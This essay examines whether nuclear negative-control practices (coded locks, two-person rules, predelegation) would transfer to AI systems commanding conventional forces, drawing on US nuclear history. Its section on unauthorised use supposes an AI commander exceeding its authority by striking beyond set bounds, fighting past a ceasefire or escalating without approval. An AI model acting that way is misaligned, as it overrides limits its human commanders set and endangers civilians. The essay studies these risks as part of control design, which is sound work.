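# Whether nuclear negative-control norms would transfer to AI command of conventional forces

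## What is negative control, and what would it mean to extend it to an AI commander?

Negative control is the general name for the extensive measures that nuclear-armed states take to prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without permission. Depending on the country, they fit coded locks to the weapons, store warheads apart from missiles, forbid anyone to be alone with a warhead, or make missile crews wait for an authenticated order from outside. Several nuclear-armed governments have also promised that a human will make any decision to launch.

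Armed forces are buying AI systems for the command of conventional forces, meaning those without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 the United States Department of War (the former Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Agent Network only advises commanders, but a later system might give orders to units itself. It is an open question whether the institutions that tightly guard nuclear weapons would insist on guarding such a system in the same way. Negative control of nuclear weapons combines several practices, so it helps to separate them before asking which would carry over.

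### The always/never dilemma

The political scientists Arceneaux and Feaver write in *The Fulcrum of Fragility* that nuclear weapons "should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorization". They call this pair of demands the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one tend to weaken the other. Pentagon insiders call it the "always/never rule", according to a footnote in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons.

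If a lock blocks arming until someone enters a code, and only the national leadership holds that code, a crew that decides to start a war on its own cannot arm the weapon. But a loyal crew cannot arm it either if the leadership lawfully decides to retaliate against an attack and an enemy missile destroys its bunker before the code goes out. The lock cannot distinguish the two cases, because no code arrives in either. A designer can reduce the risk of blocking a lawful order by giving the code to more people or keeping a copy near the crew, but each such step also makes it easier for a rogue crew to arm the weapon.

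An enemy who knows about the lock has a reason to attack the people who hold the code, which strategists call decapitation. This threat is why the "always" half matters. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) says that the worst case for an American president's decision time during the Cold War was a cruise missile from a Russian submarine close to the east coast, with little or no warning, followed at once by an attack on the missile fields. A launch of Russian intercontinental missiles, by contrast, gave 30 minutes. The paper adds that the United States never adequately solved the problem.

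The same trade-off appears when weapons have no locks. Arceneaux points out in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that a state fearing decapitation can keep its weapons fully assembled and ready, but this removes one of the barriers to a launch that nobody ordered. A state more worried about its own officers can keep the weapons in pieces, but it then needs longer to mobilise, which gives an enemy more time to destroy them.

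Negative control covers the measures that prevent use without authority, and positive control covers those that ensure an authorised order takes effect. Hayes (2021) makes a similar distinction in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* and warns that some procedures for one kind of control may work against those for the other. Official documents sometimes use the terms differently. When the Department of Defense writes that its weapons are "under positive control", it means that they are under firm control generally, including negative control.

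"Never" is also weaker than it sounds. The Department of Defense's directive, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), uses "prevent" to mean minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance. For accidents, the department's design criteria limit the chance of premature detonation to at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions, and one in a million in a credible accident such as a crash or a fire. The standard against deliberate unauthorised launch has no such figure, presumably because nobody can test a determined officer the way engineers can test a switch.

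### Who can fire, and from when

A government can favour either side of the dilemma. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision and the physical means at the centre, which favours "never" but leaves the arsenal more exposed to decapitation. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders hold the warheads and delivery systems and can fire under almost any conditions. The weapons typically have no locks, and Arceneaux and Feaver observe that such states rely almost entirely on their officers' professionalism.

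Arceneaux and a coauthor add that every state delegates at some point, because somebody in uniform has to launch the weapon, but states differ in when they do it. Delegative states do it in peacetime and assertive states late in a crisis. Under what they call conditional control, which falls between the two, leaders hold the weapons tightly in peacetime and hand them out as tension rises. This handover is dangerous because an adversary may read it as preparation for an attack, and because it brings the military into nuclear decisions just as everyone's information gets worse. In a separate essay, Arceneaux argues that early delegation makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has formally crossed a red line.

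*A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) defines delegation as ceding the ability to use nuclear weapons, regardless of who holds the authority to use them. In predelegation, a superior grants that authority in advance, under stated conditions, so the subordinate need not ask again. The United States did this in the 1950s, and *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers) takes its title from the resulting instruction. Predelegation means that killing the president no longer prevents a nuclear response, but it leaves an officer far from the capital to judge whether the conditions hold. If that officer judges badly but in good faith, the launch may count as authorised, though the president would have refused it. A state can therefore reduce "unauthorised use" on paper by authorising more uses in advance.

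### Locks and second persons

One device often discussed in nuclear control is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock in or on a nuclear weapon system that blocks arming or launching until someone enters the right code. A person can therefore have the weapon without being able to use it. Few weapons work this way; a rifle, for example, works for anyone who picks it up.

The Department of Defense's two-person rule needs no electronics. It requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon, and both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or forbidden. Crews of long-range missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers must also receive a code from outside before they can launch.

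These devices delay unauthorised use as much as they prevent it. The Department of Defense's manual on the subject, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), refers to measures that "prevent or delay" such use. Delay gives armed guards, who have orders to recover a lost weapon at once, time to do so.

Negative control checks that an order came from the right person, but it doesn't check whether the order is wise. American policy makes the president the sole authority for nuclear use, and neither a PAL nor a second officer at the console tests the president's judgment. Similarly, an AI system that obeyed its human superiors perfectly would offer no assurance that their orders were good.

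### Advice, execution and command

Richard and colleagues use "command and control" to mean a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces assigned to that commander for a mission. Command sets the intent and starting conditions, and control changes those conditions as events unfold. The definition does not specify who or what performs each function, so it can describe an AI system in either role, whether or not doctrine permits it.

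A hypothetical case helps distinguish the possible roles. A brigade commander wants to stop an enemy from crossing a river before dawn, and has forty drones, two artillery batteries and an AI system.

The system might only advise. It watches the sensor feeds, warns that a crossing at the northern ford is likely and suggests moving a battery, and the commander decides whether to give the order. Most of the scenarios Richard and colleagues work through are advisory: keeping a shared picture of the sea for a naval task group, drafting courses of action for a campaign, and proposing which units to move and where.

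The system might instead carry out a human plan. A human commander has picked the targets and the times, and the software works out which drone flies to which target and reroutes one when another fails.

Delegated command goes further. The commander tells the system to hold the river between two bridges until 06:00, attack only military vehicles, and leave everything beyond the highway alone. The system then decides which units move, what they attack and when. The comparison with nuclear control concerns this kind of AI commander. In nuclear terms, it starts at the delegative end because its authority is predelegated by design. A human sets the conditions in advance, and the system acts within them without further approval.

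The closest thing to an AI commander in Richard and colleagues is a system that turns strategic objectives into guidance for lower levels of command and adjusts priorities and resources among them without waiting for a request. They still class this as support, but the boundary between support and command isn't sharp, and a force could drift across it. A human who approves every recommendation without reading it is commanding very little. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses which sources to query already has some influence over the decision, because it shapes what the commander knows, and that such shifts often happen without anyone in the organisation having decided on them.

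An AI commander also differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. An AI commander could direct howitzers with entirely human crews, and a human colonel could command a swarm of autonomous weapons. A rule about one therefore does not cover the other, which matters because much of the existing debate is about autonomous weapons.

### Unauthorised use when the commander is software

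In the nuclear literature, the threat is a person with access to a weapon. In Arceneaux's account, a lower-level commander may deliberately bypass the chain of command, or may fire without asking in a crisis because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. Thieves and saboteurs pose the same kind of threat. Guards, codes, security investigations and medical checks on staff all protect against a person who gets hold of a weapon they should not be able to use.

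The AI commander at the river was given its drones and guns by its superior to use, so the risk is that it uses them beyond its permission. It might send drones past the highway, keep firing after 06:00, or attack a civilian ferry. It might fight on after the two governments agree a ceasefire at 04:00, because the message never arrived or because its design did not give the message priority over the task. It might calculate that the surest way to hold the river is to destroy an air-defence site deep in enemy territory, which could be tactically sound and still be an escalation that no human had approved. It might also obey a forged order sent by the enemy.

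Only the forged order has a close nuclear counterpart. Nuclear forces already have procedures so that crews can tell a genuine command from a false one, and Hayes treats such authentication as integral to the whole system. The other failures are harder to map because authority to use a nuclear weapon is close to yes-or-no, while authority in a conventional battle is limited by place, time and type of target, and those limits are often vague. Richard and colleagues note that limits of authority frequently stay ambiguous when humans hand over a high-level goal, and that an agent reasoning towards a goal can arrive at actions no designer could have listed beforehand. For example, an order to "hold the river" leaves unclear whether the air-defence site may be attacked, though a human captain would probably know or ask.

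Software also makes it harder to tell deliberate violations from accidental ones, a distinction nuclear planners keep fairly clear. The Department of Defense has one standard against deliberate launch without authority and another against inadvertent launch. Suppose the drones cross the highway. That looks like an accident if the system misread a map, but more like disobedience if crossing served its objective, and an investigator with the logs may be unable to tell which it was. The workable definition of unauthorised use is therefore any use of force outside the authority granted, whatever the cause.

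The always/never dilemma applies almost unchanged to the river crossing. If the system stops fighting whenever it loses contact with its superiors, the enemy can get across by jamming its radio. If it keeps fighting, nobody can tell it about the ceasefire. Human units have long faced a version of this problem, and air defenders work under standing orders (hold, tight or free) that set in advance what they may engage without asking. When a state writes the software's lost-contact rule, it has to decide which mistake it prefers, just as it does when it puts a lock on a warhead.

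### Preference, devices and prohibition

For nuclear weapons, states usually prefer to err on the side of non-use. Extending that preference to an AI commander would mean accepting that the system sometimes holds fire when it should have fired, in exchange for fewer unauthorised attacks. The system would halt when it loses its communications link and ask for clarification when an order is unclear.

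Using locks, codes and shared consent does not necessarily reflect a preference for restraint. An army that does not value restraint might fit them to its drones purely to stop the enemy from hijacking them. A government can also choose caution without permissive action links (PALs), by storing its warheads in pieces.

The prohibition is the principle that no machine decides. It governs who makes the decision, not how cautiously they make it. A colonel with predelegated authority and an unlocked warhead would comply with it but provide very little negative control. An AI commander that could not fire outside a coded area, needed two officers to extend that area and stopped whenever it was in doubt would satisfy the preference and use the devices, but it would breach the prohibition every time it chose a target.

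So evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A government can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch without committing to locks on its drones, and an army that buys such locks may still let software pick the targets.

There are four reasons to doubt that the nuclear pattern would carry over. Nuclear weapons may be so unlike other weapons that the habits around them would not apply to anything else. Even a badly mistaken conventional act does far less harm than a nuclear explosion, so states may be less willing to make sacrifices to prevent it. Conventional battles can move faster than humans can approve actions, and a force that waits for permission may lose to one that does not. Finally, no taboo on machine command matches the nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself and not merely unwise.

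## Who wanted nuclear weapons kept under tight control, and how tight was it?

In the United States, whose nuclear history scholars know best, the armed forces often did not want tight control over nuclear weapons. The idea that armed forces would guard an AI commander as they guard a warhead assumes that they did. Members of Congress, weapons scientists and President Kennedy pushed for locks in the early 1960s, while the country's most senior officers worried that locked weapons would fail them in a war. Politicians did not consistently favor tight control either. President Eisenhower had already authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, and the congressmen who wanted locks on weapons in Europe objected when Kennedy's officials planned to put locks on those aboard American ships.

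### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons at allied bases across Europe. Allied forces operated many of the aircraft and missiles, and American custodians were supposed to hold the warheads until a war. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, sent five members to see how this worked at more than fifteen installations in eight countries. Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the trip, wrote to Kennedy in February 1961 that the custody system was "fictional" and that he feared accidents and unauthorised use. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a presidential directive from that April on securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorised use.

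Holifield explained his worry more fully at a closed hearing in September 1962, transcribed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962). He said American custody technically satisfied the law, but in practice the allies had the weapons. Some of their governments were unstable, and he could imagine spies, saboteurs or a "Colonel's Revolt" getting hold of a bomb. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device whose master control Americans would keep. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the warheads, was on the same trip, and the commission's laboratories began work quickly.

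The permissive action link (PAL), a lock on nuclear weapons, was originally meant to stop "our allies", according to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), who also lists terrorists and rogue American troops among the people it should stop. Although Congress wanted to lock allied personnel out, they also helped guard the weapons. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), an American survey of the arrangements at the bases, describes them working so closely with the weapons that they helped enforce the rule against leaving any American alone with one.

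Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, took a broader view of what a lock was for. His memorandum, attached to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), set out four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- to stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon;
- to meet the legal and political requirement of American control;
- to stop American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis or in combat;
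- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already met part of the first aim. Nobody could fully achieve the last aim until engineers built weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. He then costed five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for quick take-off. The largest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including American weapons and even the bombs on aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962. His administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to pay for it, and Wiesner expected the work to finish in August 1964.

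The proposed hardware was crude. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. On some bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. For artillery shells and short-range missiles, troops would keep the plug in a self-destructing safe. Wiesner proposed no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small, and likely to be so near the front, that no available lock suited it.

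He argued that the locks need not slow anyone down, because leaders could keep the codes at any level of command. If necessary, they could even give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon, making it as ready to use as one without a lock. This made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that a government could fit one to every weapon without changing who controlled them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told the closed hearing that locks were useful in certain places, but he doubted that the services should fit them quickly, or at all, to weapons that only Americans could reach. He expected poor communications in a nuclear war and did not want American troops left with weapons they couldn't use because an explosion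 had destroyed the headquarters with the codes. His concern had some basis, since congressional inspectors had found that one base's line to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone wires.

Holifield was glad to hear it. He said his committee had never meant the locks for weapons aboard American ships, where they might cause needless obstruction or delay. The committee wanted protection against spies and saboteurs, not a general fail-safe. So although Holifield was the leading civilian advocate of the locks, his position on weapons held only by Americans was closer to the general's than to the president's.

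The administration continued the programme in Europe, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the highest national priority. Progress was slower elsewhere. The 1962 directive did not cover the long-range missiles based in the United States, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision about them until engineers had reported on whether locks were feasible. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs.

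### The Minuteman codes

Minuteman missiles entered service during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the force grew to a thousand. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Bruce Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary in 1962, what he had believed about the locks on the missiles. Blair was in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, and served as a Minuteman launch officer. He maintained that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it.

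The Air Force denied this in a 2014 document for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the service's own manuals. The 1973 manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. That alone is weak evidence, since a crew might have dialled in a secret code when the order came, but the launch checklist had a step for turning the switch that unlocked the missiles and no step for entering a code. A March 1978 checklist added a step for entering the code.

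His best evidence comes from the official history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the history, SAC carried out a project called Rivet Save in 1977 and had to remove the unlocking code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". From then on the code would arrive with the launch order. If SAC had to take the code away in 1977, the crews must have had it before, whatever its digits were. The Air Force's denial concerns the digits, and it may be true in the narrow sense that no crew ever unlocked its missiles for a war. But it does not address the point that matters for negative control, that for about fifteen years Minuteman crews could launch without being sent a code.

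Other barriers remained, including the rule that two officers be present. Blair writes that this rule was weak in practice, because crews slept on duty and their superiors ignored the sleeping. SAC then wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining officers would serve more often, so SAC decided to let one sleep while the other kept watch, and it needed a substitute for the second officer's oversight. The command's history confirms that the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorised launch while one officer slept. SAC adopted a strong control on its own missiles without a president forcing it to, but only once the control helped it cut staff.

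### Bombers that would not wait for the president

Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for anti-aircraft defence. In the mid-1950s air defenders could not reliably hit a fast, high-flying bomber, and a nuclear warhead's large blast made up for poor aim. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that nuclear warheads become the main armament of American air defence. It also wanted the military to have advance authority for their "instant use", because the time between detecting bombers and having to fire would be too short and confused for a call to the president. Eisenhower signed such an authorisation on 18 April 1956. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes the programme using documents collected by the historian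 Christopher Bright.

Two of the weapons were Genie, a rocket fighter aircraft carried from January 1957, and Nike Hercules, a missile the Army fired from the ground. Bright found that by 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the defence of the continent, told a magazine in 1957 that he did not need to contact Washington before using these weapons against a hostile aircraft, and that he would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

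This is the closest nuclear parallel to fast conventional battle. The officer had a particular target, a few minutes to act, and a strong chance of losing a city if he waited. Control over nuclear weapons loosened under that pressure, which weakens any claim that institutions always insist on prior approval for using a nuclear warhead.

The pressure to loosen control came partly from the need for speed and partly from the belief of Killian's panel that these weapons would do little harm. The warheads were small and would explode high up, and the panel estimated that firing all of them would release about as much energy as a single strategic weapon. That judgment lasted into the next decade. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) describes four emergencies for which commanders had instructions. In two of them, defence against an air or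 space attack and action against an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could fire at military targets without contacting the president. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson that this followed from Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. The targets in air defence were both fast and purely military, so this case cannot show which did more to loosen control.

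Eisenhower later delegated authority over other nuclear weapons too. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) publishes the detailed orders, which followed from an authorisation of May 1957. A few senior officers, including the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, could order a nuclear response if they could not reach the president in time. The orders were meant for a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad, and the authority lapsed as soon as communications returned. With one exception, the orders did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. The commander in Europe could therefore have begun a nuclear war himself if Soviet tanks were overwhelming his troops in West Germany.

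Eisenhower worried about the wording of the orders. He thought that giving a local commander the authority to use nuclear weapons would be "getting pretty far out", and he edited the drafts so that nobody could assume that authority through accident or misinformation. Only six or seven commanders were to read the orders, and he wanted the deputy defense secretary to meet them in person to make sure they all understood the letter and spirit of the text in the same way. He had commanded armies himself, and he did not trust written conditions alone to convey his intent, even to officers in whom he had great confidence.

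During the Cuban missile crisis, the air-defence rules for Florida, where Soviet bombers might arrive from Cuba, allowed only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, objected. He wanted the deadliest weapons available, reminded the Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear ones, and said that in most places his Nike Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction, to be lifted only if attacks elsewhere showed that a general war had begun. Their staff then had to check Gerhart's claim about the warheads and found that it was nearly right, though 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, but missile crews in almost any other part of the country would have had very little to fire if ordered to fight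 without nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive concludes that top officials had not realised how heavily their air-defence plans depended on nuclear weapons.

Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept Eisenhower's instructions in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Johnson's advisers proposed tightening them in October 1968. According to the National Security Archive, the old orders called for a nearly automatic full strike on both the Soviet Union and China after a surprise attack, even a small or accidental one. The new orders would let commanders make a limited response against the country responsible, and would have them answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. In *Notes of Meeting*, White House aide Tom Johnson (1968) recorded no resistance from the military. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said all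 the chiefs and commanders had been consulted and recommended approval, and the service chiefs in the room agreed.

### States that made other choices

Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry no PALs. A captain and crew need no code from London to launch the missiles, and a sealed letter from the prime minister, kept on board, tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Britain relies on the crew's discipline and on procedures that require several people to take part, so a state can evidently care a great deal about unauthorised launch and still decide against locks. Fears like Holifield's apply less to these submarines because no foreign troops are aboard, while Lemnitzer's fear applies more because a submarine may be out of contact when the order is due.

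Arceneaux traces a state's choice among delegative, conditional and assertive control to three circumstances. A nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces gives leaders a reason to have weapons ready before that enemy can overrun or destroy them. A serious threat to the regime at home gives leaders a reason to keep the weapons away from officers who might join a coup. The third circumstance is how far the armed forces run their own affairs, since a fully independent military can arrange its weapons as it likes. He tests the explanation on India, Pakistan and Britain, using interviews with Indian and Pakistani officials, and *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) adds the case of South Africa under apartheid.

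Arceneaux does not list caution for its own sake as a factor. A ruler who fears a coup keeps tight control of the warheads to protect his own position. If that threat fades while a neighboring country's army grows, he may release them to his forces sooner. If Arceneaux is right, states prefer negative control only under circumstances that some of them face and others do not.

### Civilians against officers, or organisations looking after themselves?

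Two older theories try to explain which groups inside a state want tight control of nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver's is based on relations between civilian leaders and the military. Civilian leaders would be held responsible for an unauthorized detonation, so they stress that weapons must "never" be used without permission, while officers, who have to fight the war, stress that weapons must "always" work when ordered. How tight control becomes then depends on how far the civilians trust their officers and how quickly the country might have to respond to an attack.

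Lemnitzer's testimony and the long delay in fitting locks beyond Europe fit Feaver's account well, but other episodes do not. Holifield, a civilian, opposed locks on American ships, and Eisenhower, a civilian president, handed authority to generals. The historian Peter Roman asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up control and accepted greater danger, and Burr considers the question still open. The Joint Chiefs, meanwhile, refused a field commander's request for nuclear weapons over Florida in 1962 and backed tighter orders in 1968. Feaver could reasonably answer that he describes a tendency, and that the fear of a surprise attack outweighed it in the 1950s. But he would then need a rule for when fear of the enemy outweighs distrust of the officers. Arceneaux raises a general form of this objection, borrowed from Narang, by asking which factor prevails when a state's security situation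 points to one kind of control and its civil-military relations point to another.

Scott Sagan emphasises the role of organisations. Armed services have their own routines, budgets and interests, and they run their weapons in ways that suit them, even when the result endangers the country. This explains behaviour that a contest between civilians and officers does not. Crews habitually slept through shifts because it was convenient. SAC removed the unlocking code from its launch centres when doing so reduced the staff it needed. The air-defence command had stocked its batteries so heavily with nuclear warheads that conventional defence was scarcely possible, and the people at the top learned this in the middle of a crisis.

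The theory is too flexible. A service's self-interest can explain both why SAC went fifteen years without a real code and why it then wanted one, so the theory is of little use unless someone specifies beforehand what the service will find convenient. It also struggles to explain the locks in Europe, which went ahead because a president ordered them despite his generals' doubts. Arceneaux's other complaint is that Sagan and Feaver both built their theories largely on American experience, at a time when little was known about newer nuclear states. For the American cases, Feaver better explains how the demand for locks arose, and Sagan better explains what happened to control once the services had to operate under it.

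### What has to be in place

Nuclear weapons in Europe came under tight control because someone outside the armed forces saw a specific danger and had the power to act on it. Air-defence weapons faced no such pressure and were controlled less tightly. The government announced Genie and Nike Hercules publicly and the press reported on them, yet the National Security Archive found little public dissent, and even the early anti-nuclear movement almost ignored them. Partridge described predelegation in 1957, but it caused little stir until the *New York Times* picked it up a year later. Outside pressure is not strictly necessary for tighter control, since SAC introduced its own codes in 1977 to save on staff.

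A device also has to exist, or be close enough that engineers can promise it. Agnew could propose one to the inspectors almost immediately, and by May 1962 Wiesner could tell Kennedy that the laboratories had working hardware. They had none for the Davy Crockett, so the memorandum that secured locks for other weapons left a gap there. The device also can't reduce readiness too much for the people who have to fight with it. Wiesner dealt with this by letting leaders pass the codes down the chain of command when they needed to. Nobody could do the same for Genie if the president had to approve each shot, because the attacking bomber would arrive before he could respond.

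These conclusions come from a few episodes, nearly all of them American, and don't establish how much of each condition is enough. On this evidence, a general's dislike of unauthorised attacks will not by itself produce strict limits on an AI commander. He may accept limits on what allies or contractors can do with the software while resisting limits on his own use. The case for strict limits is weakest for software that directs air defence, where there is as little time to decide as Partridge had and a mistaken shot does far less damage than a nuclear one.

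## Do the uniqueness of nuclear weapons and the scale of their harm explain the controls?

Nuclear weapons differ from other weapons in two ways that could explain why states guard them so closely. A warhead is an object that guards can count and engineers can lock, while commanding a battle means making thousands of connected decisions. One nuclear explosion can also kill more people than almost any mistake with conventional weapons. If these differences explain the controls, armed forces have little reason to apply the same controls to an AI commander. Both arguments are good, but they weaken when one AI system directs many units or when the enemy has nuclear weapons.

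### Why a warhead is easy to lock

Nuclear forces have few enough sites to list. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) estimates that an attacker would need to hit about 500 targets to destroy America's nuclear delivery systems: roughly 450 missile silos, a few dozen launch control centres, at least three airfields, two submarine bases and several storage sites. He thinks the command network behind them has only a few dozen critical points. Press is interested in how an enemy might disable such a force, but having so few sites also makes it easier to guard.

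A nuclear weapon also sits unused nearly all the time, so a lock that keeps it inert makes no difference on an ordinary day. The lock creates a risk only in the few minutes when a lawful order to use the weapon arrives and the code might not. A rifle company that needed a code before each shot would face that risk on every patrol.

Inspectors can also measure a physical weapon. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, they had to distinguish two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no equivalent measurement for AI, because nobody can yet examine a neural network and prove to other experts what harm it might do. They are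 writing about treaties, but an army has the same difficulty with its own software. It can test whether a lock holds far more easily than it can test whether an AI commander will stay within its orders.

Still, these properties only make tight control easier, and a government also has to want it. The Genie and Nike Hercules warheads were as easy to count as any others, but Eisenhower let air defenders fire them without asking him first. Britain could lock the missiles on its submarines but chooses not to.

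### A battle has no single act to lock

The AI commander holding the river in the earlier example would make thousands of decisions before dawn, such as moving a drone, looking again at a treeline, holding a battery in reserve or attacking a truck. Most of these do no harm by themselves, and some matter only because of what they lead to. For example, the system might move a battery away from the northern ford at midnight, and by three in the morning a strike beyond the highway might be the only way left to stop the crossing. A human supervisor would not find the equivalent of a launch order in that sequence.

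Conventional command includes some acts that engineers can restrict with something like a lock, and many that they can't. They can stop a drone from releasing a weapon outside a set of coordinates, whatever the AI commander decides. They can't enforce an order to attack only military vehicles this way, because something has to judge which vehicles are military, and in this case that is the system they are trying to restrain.

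Senior American officers have treated nuclear command as a special case. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody favoured military AI more strongly than he did, but that he paused at nuclear command and control. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) reports that the Center was bringing AI into conventional command at the same time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that most states will accept more autonomy in conventional systems than in nuclear ones, and Shanahan's position fits that forecast well.

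However, the separation between nuclear and conventional command is partly a matter of choice. Klare also quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the Pentagon's new network for connecting sensors and units across all the services. Hyten said that some nuclear elements would stay outside it "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business", but that the nuclear and conventional systems were "intertwined". According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for the network made nuclear integration one of its five main lines of work. If the systems become more integrated, it becomes harder to put strict controls on only one of them.

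### The arithmetic of harm

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the scale of harm could matter. Suppose a state faces one nuclear decision, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use that would kill 10 million people. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 conventional decisions in a war. Each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unauthorised attack, and each such attack kills 10 people. On average, the system carries out one unauthorised attack, so expected deaths are 10. That is a hundredth of the expected deaths in the nuclear case, even though the system makes 10,000 times as many decisions.

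The gap is much wider for each individual approval. Suppose human review always catches the error. Requiring approval for the nuclear decision then prevents 1,000 expected deaths with one interruption, while requiring it for a conventional decision prevents a thousandth of a death. If the army loses more than one life per thousand conventional decisions because of the wait for approval, perhaps because the enemy shoots first, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. A general could therefore insist on human approval for nuclear use and reject it for artillery without being inconsistent or careless.

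This is a strong argument against copying nuclear procedures wholesale, but it does not fully explain how states behave, because great potential harm does not always make them cautious. Horowitz and colleagues think that the destructive power of nuclear weapons gives military organisations a strong bias towards human control. But they also describe Perimeter, a semi-automated system that the Soviet Union reportedly built to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. They expect states that fear for their nuclear arsenals to accept riskier automation than states that feel secure. Higher stakes make both failures in the always/never dilemma worse, and a frightened government may worry more about failing to retaliate than about an accidental or unauthorised launch.

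### One fault in every unit

The calculation treated the 10,000 decisions as independent. That is a fair approximation for 10,000 human officers, who misread maps at different times and for different reasons, but copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake. In 2007, a software fault hit eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line, and all of them lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. Horowitz and colleagues use the case to show that complex software has bugs. It also shows how a bug can go unnoticed until every aircraft in a group meets the same unusual condition together.

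If the errors are independent, there is only about a 1 in 12,000 chance that seven or more of the decisions go wrong and kill at least 70 people. If instead a single fault, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, makes all 10,000 decisions go wrong, expected deaths are still 10, but the fault kills 100,000 people when it appears. That is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn 2020) gives about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians killed there.

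Most governments would treat one enormous failure as worse than a series of small ones, even if the expected deaths were the same. They can absorb small failures, but an enormous one might bring down the government or lose the war. The scale argument is therefore much weaker for an AI system that runs a whole army than for one that runs a single battery.

Thousands of people can share a fault too. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their radar systems had misidentified. Humans made the final decision to fire both times. Army investigators found that crews throughout the Patriot force had learned to trust the automation without question. Even so, the crews shot down only two friendly aircraft, and the Army later trained them on similar scenarios.

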